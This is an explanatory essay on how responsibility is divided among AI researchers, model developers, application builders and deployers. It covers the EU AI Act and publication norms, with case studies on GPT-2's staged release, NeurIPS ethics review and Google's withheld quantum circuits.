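# Responsibility at each stage of AI work: publishing research, giving access to models, building applications and deploying them

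## The four stages and who is responsible at each

An artificial intelligence system usually passes through several organisations before it affects anyone. Researchers devise a method and publish it. A company trains a model and lets others use it, another company builds a product on that model, and an employer, bank or hospital uses the product. Lawyers and policy writers call this sequence the AI value chain or supply chain. Its four stages are research publication, model access, application development and deployment. At each stage, somebody makes a decision that the next organisation has to accept.

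In a hypothetical case, a university group publishes a method for training language models to work through long, messy records. A company uses the method to train a large model and sells access to it. A start-up uses the model to build a medical assistant that reads a patient's notes and suggests diagnoses and drug doses. A hospital buys the assistant for its emergency department.

The company's product is a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms can build into many products. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) attribute this generality to the way language models are trained. The developer hides words in a vast body of text and trains the model to fill the gaps. The model thereby forms an internal representation of language, which also serves for tasks that the developer never trained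 it to do. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who holds them can run the model and alter it. Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves, for instance so that it writes like a hospital doctor.

Wang and colleagues point out that a firm can fine-tune a model without knowing how its developer built it. The developer, in turn, may not know that anyone will fine-tune it, or why. Older systems did a single task, and a new task usually required building a new model from scratch, so the people who built the model also knew its purpose. With a general-purpose model, one group may know how it was built and another what it is used for, and this causes most of the difficulty in assigning responsibility.

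### What each organisation decides, knows and controls

The researchers decide whether to publish, often together with their university or employer and the editors of a journal. They know the method and the tests they ran, but not who will use it. A group that tested its method only on legal archives, for example, would have no data on how it handles drug doses. The researchers control the wording, the code and the date until publication. Afterwards they control almost nothing, because readers still know the method even if the journal retracts the paper.

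The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives no role to researchers who publish only a method, because they supply neither an AI system nor a model. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a "provider" as anyone who develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, whether free or paid. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

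The model developer, the company that trains the model, decides who gets access to it and in what form. It can keep the model to itself, run it on its own computers and sell access, or publish the weights. It knows the training data, the test results and many of the ways the model fails, but Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) stress in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that it does not know how customers will use the model. Whether it can reverse its decision depends on the form of access. A company that hosts its model can retrain it, add filters or cut off a customer, but it loses that power once it publishes the weights or they leak. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* that it then cannot effectively shut down the systems that others build with the weights. Under the Act, the developer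 is the provider of a general-purpose AI model and must give information about the model to the firms that build on it.

As the application developer, the start-up chooses the base model and decides what the product is for. The second choice matters legally because the Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The start-up knows the task and the kind of doctor it is selling to, but it depends largely on the model developer's disclosures to understand the inside of the model. It controls the instructions given to the model, any fine-tuning, the screens doctors see and the updates. It can also withdraw the product or ship a corrected version, so its decision is much easier to undo than a publication. The Act makes it the provider of an AI system and also a "downstream provider", meaning one that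 integrates a model into a system.

The hospital decides whether to adopt the assistant, in which departments and with what human checks. It knows its patients, its staff and how rushed night shifts get. It can test the assistant on its own patients' data, which the model developer cannot do for every customer (Teichmann, 2026, *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*). It can also switch the assistant off, but it cannot undo treatment a patient has already had. Under the EU AI Act, the hospital is the "deployer", an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. Deployers of high-risk systems, the class with the heaviest duties, must provide human oversight, monitor performance and keep the system's logs for at least six months. EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt,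 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*).

Writers do not agree on names for the parties, and the meaning of "deployer" varies most. Reed and colleagues use it for the start-up and call the hospital the "user". The American telecommunications agency NTIA used it in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) both for organisations that use a finished system and for firms that build a model into their own systems.

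| In the example | Usual name | Name in the EU AI Act | Name in Reed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| University group | Researcher | None, for publishing a method | None |
| Company that trains the model | Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Developer |
| Start-up | Application developer | Provider of an AI system; downstream provider | Deployer |
| Hospital | Deployer | Deployer | Professional user |
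| Patient | Affected person | Affected person | Recipient |

### Duties that follow information and control

Barrett and colleagues, a group centred on the University of California, Berkeley, propose a rule for dividing the work. Their profile is voluntary guidance written to supplement the general risk-management framework of NIST, the US standards institute. Under their rule, an organisation should take on a risk-management task if it has enough information and capability to do something constructive about the risk, or has the opportunity to develop that capability. It should also take on the task if it has substantially more of these than anyone else in the chain.

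Under this wording, a firm cannot excuse itself by saying it lacks the means to test for a danger if it could have acquired them. The rule also covers means that a firm "reasonably believe[s]" it might have. Because the rule compares organisations in the chain with one another, the best-placed one must still try even when none is well placed. The rule does not limit a task to one organisation, so duties will overlap.

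Barrett and colleagues use the rule to list model developers' responsibilities, which include doing any testing that needs direct access to the training data or the model, looking for foreseeable misuses, taking precautions against them, and giving information to the firms downstream. The list also covers risks in research projects and in models that the developer never plans to offer to outsiders, so its scope is wider than the Act's. Application developers and deployers should establish the specific context of use, study what the model developer tells them and ask for more where they need it. They should report upstream any serious flaw, incident or near miss that could affect other customers.

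In the medical example, the model developer would find out whether its model garbles numbers in long records. The start-up would test suggested doses for children, for the very old and for people with kidney disease. The hospital would compare the assistant's suggestions with what its own doctors prescribe and tell the start-up about near misses. If the model seemed to be at fault, the start-up would tell the developer, since other firms' products use the same model. NTIA also concluded from the public comments it had gathered that information has to travel in both directions, with intended uses passed downstream and actual effects reported back.

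Teichmann finds four principles behind the AI Act's division of duties: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. All but benefit are close to the Berkeley rule. Benefit is a different kind of reason, a version of "the polluter pays", and it can conflict with the other three. For example, a hospital that saves money with the assistant benefits a good deal but has almost no way to examine the model inside it.

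Control is also an unreliable basis for a duty, because an organisation can give it away. According to Teichmann, the Act treats openly released models more lightly because their developers no longer control downstream use, so the burden moves to whoever uses the model. That seems right for the period after release, but before release the developer has full control and chooses whether to give it up, so the same principle supports more checking at that point. Barrett and colleagues reach roughly this conclusion, recommending that a developer that plans to offer its weights for download first release the model in stages.

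A more serious problem is that the information may not exist anywhere in the chain. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a firm at the end of the chain may be unaware of a risk. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from how several suppliers' technologies interact, and appear only when somebody uses them together. Better disclosure would help with commercial secrecy but not with risks that come from interaction, where each organisation can do its own tasks properly and the patient still gets the wrong dose.

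### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Thompson (1980) argued that so many public officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it becomes hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, according to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote. She found the problem at four levels. Companies produce software without any one person deciding everything, separate teams write separate parts, each program depends on other programs, and all of them depend on hardware that can itself fail.

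Cooper and colleagues add that machine learning makes the problem recursive, because a product may contain a pre-trained model that is itself the work of many hands. They also warn against giving up, because they see tracing a harm back through the chain as a technical problem that engineers can address.

Suppose the medical assistant suggests a standard dose of an antibiotic for a woman whose kidneys are failing. A doctor accepts the suggestion, and the drug injures her. An inquiry finds that the university group measured average accuracy and never looked at rare values. The model developer had warned, in general terms, that its model sometimes misreads numbers. The start-up had tested the assistant on typical patients, and the hospital had dropped a pharmacist's second check to save time. Any one of the four might have prevented the injury by acting differently, so each can truthfully say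 that the other three share the blame.

Thompson argued for judging each person separately, by asking whether their act or omission helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected blaming the collective as a whole, and he also rejected blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy. The medical chain has no top in any case. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he later examined the excuses that people offer in reply, and several of them fit AI companies rather well.

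The most common excuse in research is "If we hadn't published it, someone else would have." Thompson replies that if the excuse works for one group, it works for every other group, and then nobody is responsible for an act that somebody performed. He would count an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had there been no other sufficient cause. That makes the researchers one cause among many, which falls far short of showing that an inquiry should single them out.

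Ignorance excuses only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive need not have foreseen the particular error if errors of that kind were probable. The start-up therefore has a weak excuse, since any firm that sells dosing advice should expect some patients to have kidney disease. The hospital's excuse is not much stronger, because Teichmann gives doctors' over-reliance on a diagnostic tool as an example of a risk that a hospital can foresee. The hospital might also plead compulsion, arguing that every assistant on the market had the same weakness. Thompson would answer that having few options changes what an organisation is responsible for but does not remove its responsibility, and this hospital could have kept its pharmacist.

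So we can identify more fault in the chain than it first seems. Thompson concedes, though, that everyone's share of blame can still add up to less than the damage. He proposes that an organisation name particular people in advance to watch over its structure and correct it, so that after the next failure everybody knows who had that job. These overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which conflict because insiders learn most from colleagues they are close to. He admits the irony that his cure for too many hands is "more hands", with precisely defined responsibilities.

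A single company can do this. Barrett and colleagues suggest three lines of defence: the research team, a risk-management team and an internal audit, with the last two reporting to the board. When the work is split between a university, two companies and a hospital, nobody has the authority to appoint an overseer unless a contract or a regulator grants it. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the AI Act fills this gap, because it addresses fragmented responsibility by relying on providers to disclose information. They argue that AI agents, systems that carry out long series of actions with little human supervision, widen the differences in what each party knows.

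Regulators also focus on some stages more than others. Researchers at MIT used a language model to sort a large collection of AI governance documents by the stages they cover, and found that the documents mention risks most often when discussing deployment and operation, and less often when discussing data collection. The organisations told most about risk are therefore often those that know least about how the model was made.

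### Where the stages overlap

The example gives each stage to a different organisation, but in practice one organisation often handles several. A large technology company may invent a method, train a model with it, build a product on the model and use the product in its own offices. Under the Act, a firm that integrates its own model into a system counts as a downstream provider, as the start-up does, and has the duties of each role it fills. Information should move more freely within such a company, because trade secrecy doesn't prevent its departments from sharing it. But the company has no outside customer with a reason to ask difficult questions, and the work is still divided among many people in different departments.

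Retraining makes it less clear whether the start-up is also a model developer. If the start-up fine-tunes the model on a hundred thousand patient records, it knows things about the resulting model that the original developer does not, and Barrett and colleagues warn that fine-tuned models often have capabilities the base model lacked. They therefore advise anyone who substantially changes a model to consider the guidance for model developers, including the tests that require access to the new training data. The legal threshold is much higher, since the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a modifier as the provider of a new model only when the modification takes more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original.

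The stages can also happen together or out of order. A research group that posts a model's weights with its paper publishes a result and releases a model at the same time, and the release is harder to assess than the result. If a company's engineers work with a new model for months before anyone outside can buy it, the company has deployed the model before making any decision about access.

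## Deciding whether to publish a research result

Machine learning researchers usually publish their findings free of charge, often with the code, and other groups check the work and build on it. But some results also help people who want to cause harm. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) point to this conflict within the Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI. One of its principles advises restricting access when misuse is likely and would endanger public health or safety, while another says that AI research should stay open and accessible to all.

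The university group in the medical example faces a mild form of this choice. Its method helps a language model work through long, messy records. A fraudster could use it on a stolen mailbox to find out who pays whom in a company, then write a convincing false invoice. Before publishing, the group needs to work out exactly what it would release, who could use it for harm or for defence, and how soon others would find it anyway. Someone other than the authors should then check the answers.

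### What exactly would be released

A research group could publish the idea in outline, the method in detail, the code, the training data or a trained model's weights, and each helps different people. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, who are skilled enough to use a result but could not have discovered it themselves. A new insight mostly helps very capable groups that were already close to finding it. Code helps less skilled people, because experts can rebuild it from the paper. Weights help anyone who cannot afford to train the model.

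Publishing some results helps a wider range of attackers than publishing others. If only a handful of scientists could have made a discovery, publishing it helps even the most capable attackers. If the release is a program that anyone can run, it helps beginners. In the mailbox case, the paper alone might help a criminal gang with its own engineers, while the weights would help a lone fraudster with a rented computer. The group can therefore decide about each separately, for example by publishing the paper and holding back the weights.

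Publishing research can create risks even when no code is released. *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) uses the term "attention hazard" for research that alerts people to a harmful use they had not thought of. Staying silent is not an easy remedy, because companies may build defences only in response to public concern. For example, publicity about voice cloning could give fraudsters an idea, but it could also push telephone companies to make it harder to fake a caller's number.

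Ovadya and Whittlestone also explain why it is hard to judge results one at a time. Two results that look harmless separately may be dangerous in combination, and a field may advance in such small steps that no single paper looks dangerous.

### Who could use it, for harm or for defence

A new capability causes little damage until people with bad intentions learn of it and believe it would help them. Whether they can then get it working depends on whom they can hire, how much of the research they must reproduce and how well it fits the way they already operate. Telephone fraudsters, for instance, could add a cloned voice without changing much else. Finally, they have to gain enough from it to keep using it.

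Ovadya and Whittlestone use this sequence to answer researchers who argue that a capability must be safe because nobody has misused it yet. Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expression in a video as it plays, had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy-to-use product. They thought the lack of a product made harmful use much less likely, but this could change as soon as somebody built one, and wider access is hard to reverse.

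Shevlane and Dafoe weigh how much publication helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. Defenders benefit if they learn something new from it, enough people work on a solution, a solution exists and it can reach everyone who needs it. Software bugs usually meet these conditions, so computer security researchers customarily warn the software's maker about a bug, give it time to write a patch and then publish. The maker can often produce the patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely and reaches many users through automatic updates. Publication also helps attackers less because they were fairly likely to find the bug on their own.

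The custom of disclosing security flaws works badly when a flaw has no easy fix. In 2003 a researcher with a computer-security background published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. Locksmiths called him irresponsible because the only way to fully fix the problem was for every building's owner to give up master keys. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, since the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb without helping anyone build a better shelter.

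Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the weaknesses exposed by AI research are often harder to fix than software bugs, as flaws in locks are. This is because AI automates things that people do, and its misuse tends to exploit ordinary social habits. They cite criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The fraud relied on people recognising one another by voice, a habit that nobody can patch and few would want to give up. Machine-written text poses a similar problem, because people who learn to distrust what they read may also distrust true reports.

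Software that detects AI output is often proposed as a safeguard, but attackers can adapt to it. The developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that after they filtered out the articles their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless they retrained the detector on many of them. Even a detector that works may be impractical, since catching cloned voices, for example, could mean monitoring private telephone calls and raising false alarms about genuine ones.

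Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will, on balance, worsen security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They argue from general features of the field, not from measurements, so a research group cannot judge its own paper from their conclusion alone. They also leave out other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and outsiders' ability to see what laboratories are doing, which could outweigh a loss of security.

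The argument also depends on the kind of misuse. If an AI method is dangerous mainly because it finds software bugs, the defence is a patch, and the older custom may fit well. The mailbox fraud deceives people, so the best defence is probably for staff to telephone a supplier before paying an unusual invoice, and every company would have to learn that habit separately.

### How soon others would find it

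If attackers would soon have the result anyway, publishing it does little extra harm. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging this by what the most capable attackers can do. A state may employ people who can reproduce a language model unaided, but most fraudsters do not. Even a group that can rebuild a model from a paper might never have thought of the idea itself. Publication also does little for defenders who would have found the result anyway. Large platforms such as Facebook, for example, employ many AI researchers and may well discover it themselves.

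Researchers also defend publishing by arguing that another group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument from the decision and advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Thompson gave a similar answer to the same excuse. That answer is convincing about blame but is a weaker guide to action, because a group that holds back cannot make anyone else do so. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the defector problem, in which those who ignore an agreement to hold back gain a competitive edge.

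A delay may still be worthwhile if defenders use the time. Whittlestone and Ovadya see this as one of the main things researchers disagree about, along with how large the dangers are and whether much more powerful systems are coming soon.

### The staged release of GPT-2

All three disagreements came up in 2019 over GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. So in February it published a paper about the model but released only the smallest of four versions. It released the other three over the next nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues at OpenAI and its outside partners, sets out the timetable.

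| Month in 2019 | Size of model released, in parameters (weights) | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Paper and blog post |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four models; a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report; code for a stronger detector |

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages to learn from each model before releasing a larger one, since larger models wrote better text. Meanwhile, it monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found people discussing misuse, but the discussion had declined by mid-May, and those involved showed little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues attribute much of the discussion to press coverage of the February announcement, which makes the announcement an attention hazard.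 They found no clear cases of people sharing malicious code and no large-scale misuse. They admit that this kind of monitoring would miss states and sophisticated criminals, and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

OpenAI also gave four research organisations early access, under contracts or through a secure interface. The standard contract required partners to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and OpenAI could refuse permission only on safety grounds. Researchers at Cornell University picked the most readable news stories the models had written and showed them to people. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time. The figure was around 75% for the two larger models, which was statistically similar to the figure for real *New York Times* articles.

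A group at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that it learned to reproduce each ideology fairly quickly. Fine-tuning also made the text much harder for Grover's detector to identify. OpenAI's strongest detector identified the largest model's output with about 95% accuracy. Solaiman and colleagues did not draw strong conclusions from this result, because most such tests assume an attacker who makes little effort to evade detection.

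Research on GPT-2's capabilities was rather worrying, but the evidence of how people were using it was reassuring. When OpenAI released the full model, it relied mainly on that evidence and on the useful applications it had seen, such as code completion and grammar correction tools. It also accepted that withholding the model could no longer achieve much, because it had already described GPT-2 and released smaller versions, so a motivated group could reproduce the full model.

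Some outsiders had already replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, meant to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published theirs in August, partly to show how easy it was. OpenAI had been largely unable to find out how such efforts were going. The value of a delay depends on whether and how soon other laboratories will publish similar systems, and OpenAI had to guess at this before its February announcement.

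Many prominent researchers criticised the decision. Whittlestone and Ovadya report that Zachary Lipton suggested withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. Others borrowed their reasoning from computer security, according to Shevlane and Dafoe. Gokaslan objected that the delay lasted several months, while software researchers often wait only about one month. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, at first said that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he said that they were, and that researchers needed open access to guard against misuse. Rowan Zellers, who led the work on Grover, argued that malicious groups could easily build their own models and that defenders needed to study the threat. For several months, his team nonetheless required researchers to request the larger Grover weights by email,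 and then released them to everyone.

OpenAI replied that open models help defenders but also make misuse possible, and that no defence is impenetrable. It judged that staged release had mostly affected attackers with low or moderate skill. The Goldilocks zone predicts this result, because OpenAI had published the method at the start and withheld mainly the weights and training data. Well-funded groups could train their own model, so the delay mattered most to people who could run a large model but not train one.

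Nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February, so the case cannot show whether the delay prevented any harm. The Brown students' version suggests that the delay kept a comparable model from the public for about six months at most. The argument for the delay as practice for more dangerous models is stronger, because far more capable language models did follow.

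### Who should review the decision

Authors usually understand their result better than anyone else. But they need publications for jobs and grants, and they may know little about fraud or propaganda. The Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil-society groups, made six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), which divides the work of checking for risks between authors and the institutions around them.

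| Addressed to | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Individual researchers | Report the paper's contribution and motivation, its possible consequences and the computing power used. Make discussion of consequences a normal part of research. |
| Research leaders | Review possible consequences early in a project. Commend researchers who identify harmful ones. |
| Conferences and journals | Have peer reviewers judge how well authors have considered consequences. Set up a separate process to judge the risks themselves. |

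The computing power used for a model is a rough guide to who could reproduce it. An early review lets a team change its plans while that is still easy, so conferences should rarely have to withhold a finished paper. The partnership also suggests that authors concentrate on what their own result adds. A small improvement to face recognition needs only a sentence citing earlier work on surveillance, while a major advance needs a proper discussion.

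Under the recommendations for conferences, ordinary peer reviewers would decide whether the authors had thought seriously about harm, and experts from several disciplines would separately decide whether the harm was bad enough to delay the paper, cut parts of it or refuse it. If a conference rejected papers because of the dangers their authors described, authors would describe fewer dangers. Separating the two decisions only partly removes this incentive, since a frank paper is still more likely to attract the experts' attention.

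The partnership acknowledges that its proposals could have drawbacks. A review that misses something serious may create a false sense of security, which could be more dangerous than having no review. Authors may hide risks or play down their contribution to avoid extra scrutiny, and companies may discuss minor problems to distract from those in their main business. A careful account of possible misuse could serve as a guide for criminals. Researchers might avoid basic work that has no obvious benefit, and reviewers are already short of time. The partnership's default is therefore still to publish as widely as possible, with restrictions only in rare cases.

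### How a conference reviews a risky paper

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most prestigious in the field, has tried several versions of such a review. In 2020 it required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact. It also rejected four papers that year on ethical grounds, after advice from ethics reviewers (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*).

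The broader impact statement confused many authors. According to the Partnership on AI, some took it as an invitation to describe benefits, as they would in an American grant application, while others thought they should list only harms. In 2021 NeurIPS introduced a checklist that covers reproducibility, research ethics and negative effects on society. The checklist is still compulsory, but authors no longer have to write a separate section on broader impacts. Reviewers do not normally reject a paper because its authors answered "no" to a checklist question.

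Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, a paper's reviewers can trigger an ethics review by flagging a possible violation of the conference's code of ethics. So can the area chair, the senior researcher who oversees them. A flagged paper goes to ethics reviewers, who comment on the risks and recommend ways to reduce them. The authors can respond, and the original reviewers and area chair take the comments into account.

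Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but the program chairs, who run the selection, can do so in extreme cases, however good the science is. NeurIPS (2026) says in its call for ethics reviewers that such rejections are rare, and that in past cases it gave the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. It asked each volunteer to review up to five papers, mostly during two weeks in July.

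The NeurIPS review process can block a paper only from the conference. NeurIPS lets authors post a paper online before or during review, so many results are public before anyone flags them. Rejecting one of these papers denies the authors a conference publication but leaves the paper online. The process also depends on an ordinary reviewer noticing the problem, and most reviewers are specialists in machine learning.

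The code's instructions to authors can conflict, and an author with a risky model has to decide which matters more. Under the code, authors should release models with a high risk of misuse under safeguards, for example by making users accept a code of conduct. They should also provide enough information to reproduce the results, which can include the weights.

NeurIPS does not publicly label papers that reviewers flag for ethical concerns, and it publishes an ethics review only if the paper is accepted and its authors agree. This protects people from unfair suspicion, but it leaves other researchers without a body of precedent to learn from. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) recommended keeping a record of papers rejected for their risks, with their subfields and the authors' institutions.

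### Review before anything is public

A review can prevent a release only if it happens before the paper goes online, which in practice means within the university or company. According to Whittlestone and Ovadya, Google said in 2019 that it checks research for possible abuse before releasing it, weighing the scale of the benefits and risks, how unusual the work is and what could reduce the danger. Whittlestone and Ovadya think such reviews need established procedures, partly so that laboratories cannot use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. For the university group, a useful review might need only a colleague from another team and someone who investigates payment fraud.

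Many researchers would probably accept pre-publication review of work that might cause harm. In September and October 2019, shortly before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences. They asked whether companies, governments and universities that do machine-learning research should practise such review, and 59% agreed, 20% strongly and 39% somewhat. Support was higher among those who knew more about AI safety or gave it a higher priority.

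The result needs some caution because only 524 of the 3,030 people contacted (17%) took part, and they were more likely to work in universities than those who did not reply. The answers are also seven years old. The question described review as a strong norm or policy of serious discussion about the ethics of publishing, so respondents who agreed did not necessarily think anyone should have the power to stop a paper.

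The same researchers valued openness much more for some parts of a result than for others. Of those asked about each item, 84% said that authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, while 22% said the same of the trained model.

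## Withholding part of a result

Authors who think a paper is risky have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They can delay the paper, redact it, show it to selected people first, restrict access to the data, or prove that they have a result without explaining how they got it. Each option keeps information from attackers, but also from defenders and from anyone who wants to check the work.

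### Choosing what to hold back

The university group could use any of these approaches for its method of working through long, messy records. It could delay the paper by three months, which would give companies time to prepare for mailbox fraud, but only if someone tells them what to prepare for. It could publish everything except the training details, which works until a competent reader figures them out. It could brief the fraud teams at a few large banks, but other banks would stay exposed and any recipient might leak the warning. It could keep its collection of records on a secure server and let approved researchers run their analyses there. Or it could publish evidence that the method reaches a stated accuracy and keep the method secret.

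Authors often combine these choices. For example, the computer-security custom of warning a software maker about a flaw before publishing it combines selective disclosure with a delay. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, an article from the security company Trail of Bits, describes current best practice as waiting 30 days after the patch before publishing the technical details. The wait gives users time to install the patch, and publication then helps defenders who rely on the details.

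How much to withhold from each defender depends on what that defender would do with the information. A finance department needs to know only that convincing false invoices are coming. A company that builds email filters needs examples, and perhaps the method too. The group should write down what it is withholding, from whom, why and until when, because otherwise nobody is likely to notice when the reason no longer applies.

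### Google's hidden quantum circuits

In 2026 Google tested the last and least familiar choice, a proof without details, in a field outside AI. Elliptic curve cryptography protects most cryptocurrencies, among other systems, and a large enough quantum computer could break it, though nobody has built one that large. In March, Babbush and Neven (2026) estimated in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could break this cryptography in a few minutes. That was about a twentieth of the number of qubits previously thought necessary.

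The estimate relied on more efficient circuits, the sequences of operations that the machine would carry out. After talking to the US government, Google published the estimate and withheld the circuits. Defenders did not need the circuits, because post-quantum cryptography already exists and resists these attacks. They mainly needed to know how urgently to install it. But Google could not simply ask people to trust its figures, since an unfounded estimate can itself damage a cryptocurrency by frightening its holders.

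Google therefore published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the secret behind it. Trail of Bits explains the idea with a program that adds two secret numbers. Someone runs it on 2 and 3 and publishes the answer, 5, with a proof that the program ran correctly. Anyone can check the proof without learning whether the secret numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

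The secret in Google's proof was a circuit for adding two points on an elliptic curve, a step that the full attack repeats many times. The program simulated the circuit on 9,024 random inputs and stopped if any answer was wrong. It also counted the qubits and the Toffoli gates, operations that largely determine how long the attack would take. The published proof showed that Google had a circuit that passed the test within the stated limits.

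Two weeks later, Trail of Bits published a proof that appeared to beat Google's on every measure, although it had not found a better circuit. Google's program did not check that each operation in the secret circuit had a valid code, so an invalid code could make the program perform a Toffoli gate without counting it. The program also let a circuit use the same qubit as input and output, which erases information, something the gates of a real quantum computer cannot do. The forged circuit used about six million Toffoli gates, but the count in the proof was zero.

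Google fixed the program, and the bugs did not affect its scientific claims. Trail of Bits concludes that a zero-knowledge proof still requires trust, but in programming languages, compilers and cryptographers instead of scientific experts. The firm could find the bugs only because Google had published the simulator and clear instructions for using it. Anyone who withholds a result in this way should therefore publish the checking program and invite people to attack it.

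The secret lasted about two months, until André Schrottenloher of the French institute Inria read the Google team's earlier papers and built circuits that need similar resources. One of those papers, on a different quantum algorithm, had described a way to multiply numbers using less memory, and multiplication is also the part of adding points on a curve that takes the most resources. *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) compares the two sets of circuits. The table also includes the forged one.

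| Circuit for one addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Trail of Bits, forged | 1,164 | 0 reported |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

Secrecy of this kind helps only if it lasts until the defence is in place. A software company may need a month to fix a bug, but Google's own target for moving to post-quantum cryptography is 2029, and some companies will be slower, so two months of secrecy made almost no difference to them. The leak did no immediate harm because nobody has a machine that can run the circuits.

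The case is less informative about secrets that are better kept. Gidney, who found the improved circuits, admits in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that the team knew its earlier papers revealed the method and did not expect the secret to last the year. Gidney also writes that keeping one secret requires keeping others, because different circuits use the same basic parts. A research group should therefore reread its own publications before it withholds anything.

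### Do Gidney's objections apply to AI?

Gidney now thinks that "We should just publish openly", for three reasons. Announcing a secret result draws attention to the problem. Just knowing that a solution exists can help someone find it. Criminals or governments also learn from the announcement whom to threaten for the details.

He bases the point about attention partly on the small size of his field, quantum computing, where publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. AI research is already enormous, so a mysterious announcement is unlikely to enlarge it much. But the announcement could still send many researchers towards a neglected topic, such as a new way to remove a model's safeguards. News coverage also reaches criminals, as OpenAI found when articles about GPT-2 prompted discussion of misuse.

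His second reason applies more strongly to AI. Researchers spend much of their time and money on ideas that fail, so competitors learn where to invest when they see that one has worked. An AI company reveals this whenever it sells access to a model with a new ability, even if it never publishes a paper. Reproducing the result still takes computers and engineers, however, so the demonstration helps rival companies and governments a good deal but hardly helps a lone fraudster.

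Gidney's example of coercion is someone beating a researcher with a rubber hose. He says it would be idiotic to announce such a secret if quantum computers able to use it already existed. Computers that can run AI models do exist, so a stolen method or set of weights would be useful immediately. A thief would probably find hacking, bribery or a generous job offer easier than violence. Large AI companies are obvious targets whatever they announce, so announcing a secret mostly adds danger for small groups that weren't already targets.

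AI researchers can also use zero-knowledge proofs less often, because these proofs cover only claims that a program can check. A group might use one to prove that its model solved a certain number of puzzles on a fixed test, but not that its method would fool an accountant, because that depends on how people behave.

### Restricting data about viruses

A biology laboratory can often publish its conclusions while controlling access to the measurements behind them. In February 2026, researchers proposed in *Science* that governments restrict a small part of the data that could be used to train AI models to design dangerous viruses. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels and suggests controls for each.

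| Level | Data covered | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is most biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access, with logs of who took what and limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outdoors or escape detection | Verified identity, hardware keys and hidden marks that help trace leaks |
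| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval for each use, inside a secure research environment |
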